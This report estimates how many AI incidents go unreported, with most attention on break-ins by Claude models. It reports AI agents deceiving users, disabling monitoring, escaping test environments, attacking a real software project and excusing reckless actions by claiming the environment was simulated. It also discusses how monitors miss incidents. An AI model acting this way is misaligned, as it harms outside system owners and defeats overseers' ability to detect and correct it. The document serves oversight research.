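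The estimate is too low when both searches tend to miss the same incidents, even if neither search influences the other. Suppose there are 40 incidents, of which 20 are easy to find and 20 are hard. Each search finds a random 80% of the easy ones and a random 10% of the hard ones. Each list then has 18 incidents, and about 13 are on both. The formula gives 18 × 18 ÷ 13, or about 25, which is 15 fewer than the true total.

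The estimate can also be too high. Outsiders seldom announce incidents that are already public, which makes the overlap between their list and a developer's artificially small. If the two lists don't overlap, the formula gives an infinite total.

Kolomiiets considered using capture–recapture to estimate how many aviation events every authority had missed, but decided against it because the global compilations that could have served as an independent list were already among the collection's sources.

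The closest thing to an independent list of Anthropic's incidents has one entry. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, describes how an outsider named Boyd identified the malicious package that Mythos 5 had uploaded. Boyd seems to have written up his findings in early August, shortly after Anthropic disclosed the incident, so the disclosure may have helped him. One match is almost no help in estimating the total. But package registries and website owners have records that a developer's search doesn't cover, and a list compiled from those records could miss different incidents than the developer's search does.

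### How often people find the same software flaw

Software security has larger lists to compare. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US research organisation, studied more than 200 exploitable flaws from a private stockpile in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. If the stockpile were a fair sample of all secret flaws, about 17 would remain hidden for each one that outsiders found in a year.

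Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found a much higher rate in *Taking Stock* (2017). They examined more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, the Android operating system and a widely used encryption library. Someone else independently discovered 15–20% of them within a year, which implies between four and six hidden flaws for each one found.

Both results could be right about the flaws they cover, but neither covers a fair sample of all flaws. The owner of a stockpile wants flaws that will stay secret, so it has reason to keep those that are hard to find. Herr and colleagues used public bug records, which contain flaws that many people were looking for, often for a reward.

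The length of the period matters even more. In RAND's data, outsiders found less than 1% of the flaws over 90 days and about 40% over 14 years. For each flaw found, more than 99 stayed hidden over 90 days, compared with about 1.5 over 14 years.

Rediscovery rates for software flaws probably overstate how often more than one person would find the same AI incident. A flaw usually stays in the software until somebody fixes it, so many people have a chance to find it. But an agent may break into a system only once, and the evidence disappears when the owner deletes the logs.

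### Heinrich's triangle and other borrowed ratios

The best-known ratio in workplace safety comes from *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) by Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at a US insurance company. He estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. If the same ratio held for AI, Anthropic's four serious break-ins would imply 116 minor incidents and 1,200 near-misses.

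Critics have attacked both the numbers and how managers use them. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, could not find Heinrich's original data and noted that the explanation of the ratio changed between editions of the book. Frank Bird's later study of about 1.75 million accident reports gave 600 near-misses for each serious injury, twice Heinrich's figure.

Preventing minor accidents won't necessarily prevent a proportional number of severe ones if the two have different causes, though many managers also concluded from the triangle that it would. Reminding warehouse staff to lift boxes properly may prevent hundreds of sore backs without making a chemical tank any less likely to explode. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found in 2000 that US airlines with more non-fatal incidents on record had, if anything, lower passenger death rates. Some of those airlines may have been better at reporting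 incidents.

Heinrich's ratio is partly defensible because he was writing about accidents of the same kind. A steady ratio is more plausible for falls from ladders, for example, than for all accidents in a factory. But even a correct triangle only compares the number of mild events with the number of severe ones, and does not show how many of either are hidden.

Borrowing a hidden-to-public ratio directly from another industry works no better. The highest measured capture rate in aviation, for wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft, implies about 0.1 hidden events for each public one. The capture rate for attacks by the Hive ransomware gang implies four. Using the first ratio to predict the second would give an estimate 40 times too low. It would be just as far off for wildlife strikes on all civil aircraft, if their capture rate is as low as 20%.

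Ratios may not carry over between two sources on AI either. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) found that internal monitoring had detected 24 of 480 public AI incidents, or 5%. But in the analysis of cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of incidents, so monitors must have reported about 62%. If an analyst used these percentages as recall rates for the monitor with 600 genuine flags, the first would give an estimate of 12,000 events and the second about 970.

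Neither percentage is a true recall rate. Problems that a company catches and fixes quickly rarely reach a public database, so the database figure makes internal monitoring look worse than it is. The cloud figure leaves out undetected incidents, which makes monitoring look better than it is.

News-based lists may not even show when a risk changed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used the AI Incident Database to divide the history of self-driving cars into phases of risk, then compared the result with California's compulsory reports. Agreement between the two was 0.062, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

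### What is different about AI

Stored transcripts give AI developers better records than most of the industries discussed so far have. Developers can also plant test cases among real transcripts to measure how many of them a search finds.

METR's list gives some reason for optimism about such searches. None of its 44 incidents involved an agent that effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. However, OpenAI has since published two cases in which agents turned monitoring off. METR also relies mostly on public reports. Companies shared only two of the 44 incidents with it privately, and it can't rule out that they missed or withheld much more severe ones.

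Agents can also give a false account of what they did. In 25 of METR's 44 incidents, the agent exceeded its task and deceived its user to some extent. In five, it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked closely. A company that relied on agents' summaries to find incidents would therefore miss some of the most important ones.

AI systems also change faster than researchers can measure them. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) describes an experiment in which Anthropic restarted models from the same point in a transcript. Mythos 5 began an attack on a real software project in 83% of the reruns, and three other models did so in 0–13%. In a separate set of simulated tests, Mythos 5 tried to escape its test environment in 59% of runs, but its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in none. A new model could therefore make last quarter's incident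 rate useless. If the new model's misbehaviour is harder to detect, the ratio of hidden to public incidents could also change.

Outside victims are a less reliable second source for AI incidents than for ransomware or plane crashes, since those that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing.

Developers can publish rates that public lists can't provide, although a rate alone doesn't give a total. Anthropic estimates that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, or 1 in 4,000, the model took a reckless, dishonest or destructive action and justified it by saying that the environment was simulated. The environment was simulated in these cases, so they were closer to hazards than near-misses. But Mythos 5 used the same justification when it attacked real systems.

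### Capabilities that developers have not published

A developer could publish every incident and still not disclose what its newest model can do. Since hidden capability isn't a count of events, a capture rate doesn't apply to it, but one way to measure it is the time between a model's first internal use or result and the first public account of it.

METR's 5 November 2026 report on Anthropic's internal research revealed three unreleased models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames and the month Anthropic finished training each one. The table also includes the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's January incident.

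| Model | Earliest known internal date | First public account | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | In tests in January 2026 | Release of Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Up to about 5 weeks |
| Model 2 | Training finished in July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 3–4 months |
| Model 3 | Training finished in August–September 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 1–3 months |
| Model 4 | Training finished in September–October 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Up to about 2 months |

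The true gaps are probably longer, because developers often test a model before its training ends. The table also covers only one company, and only models that somebody eventually disclosed. METR mentioned a fourth unreleased model that dates from 2022, so some gaps last for years.

The public can know what a model can do without having access to it. According to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*, Anthropic published benchmark results for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 although it didn't plan to release the model publicly. The public now also knows that Models 2 to 4 exist, but has little detail about what they can do. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions.

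Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended these cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

Leaving out unreleased models changes the apparent speed of progress. Anthropic's published estimate was that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before, while METR, which included the unreleased models, estimated 1.9 times. The difference is well within METR's margin of error (1.5 to 2.8). But thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos could explain the results from the public models alone, and that the internal models rule this out. At METR's rate, a four-month gap between internal and public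 models hides nearly eight months of progress at the earlier pace.

Hidden incidents are also harder to estimate when outsiders don't know which models developers have. One of Anthropic's break-ins involved an unreleased research model, and outsiders can't calculate an incident rate for a model they don't know about. Independent reviews go out of date as developers train new models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but its assessment period ended on 16 March, months before Anthropic finished training Models 2 to 4.

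### A range for serious break-ins by Claude

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends using authoritative figures where they exist, combining partial sources where they don't, and otherwise using ranges from experts. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, it recommends giving no estimate.

AI near-misses currently fall into that last category. Anthropic's widest scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which would include about nine near-misses if one transcript in a million contained one, and about 9,200 if one in a thousand did. Nothing that Anthropic has published rules out either figure.

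A narrower class of event allows a range. Consider break-ins by Claude models into outside organisations' live systems, during Anthropic's own tests and training up to its September 2026 disclosure, that were at least as severe as the four known ones. Anthropic has published every such incident it says it found, so the hidden ones are those that its searches missed. The total is

4 ÷ (share in the searched transcripts × share flagged by the first scan × share recognised by Claude).

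The last column of the table shows how the total changes when one input varies across its range and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Range | Middle value | Basis | Resulting total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents found | 4 | 4 | Measured | – |
| Share of incidents in the searched transcripts | 80–100% | 90% | Assumed | 7–9 |
| Share of those that the first scan flagged | 70–99% | 85% | Assumed | 7–10 |
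| Share of flagged incidents that Claude recognised | 9–99% | 67% | Borrowed | 5–55 |

The middle values give a total of about eight break-ins, or one hidden break-in for each public one. Taking the best value of every input gives four, and taking the worst gives 76, so the ratio of hidden to public break-ins is between 0 and 18. This range leaves out the effect of chance on how many incidents a search finds, so the true uncertainty is wider.

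The range is wide mostly because it is uncertain how well Claude recognises a break-in. The 67% estimate comes from Anthropic's offline monitor, which would have caught two of the three main incidents. With only three incidents, the true share could be from 9% to 99% at 95% confidence. The monitor is also a different tool from the scan. The scan picked out all four known incidents, which would put its recall at 40% or more and lower the worst case from 76 to 18. But Anthropic already knew about those four, and unknown incidents may be harder to recognise.

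Anthropic could narrow the range by planting 100 realistic break-ins among the flagged transcripts. If Claude recognised 90 of them, its true recall would probably be between 82% and 95%, and the worst case would fall to about nine incidents. Having Claude scan another 100 million transcripts without testing its recall would help far less.
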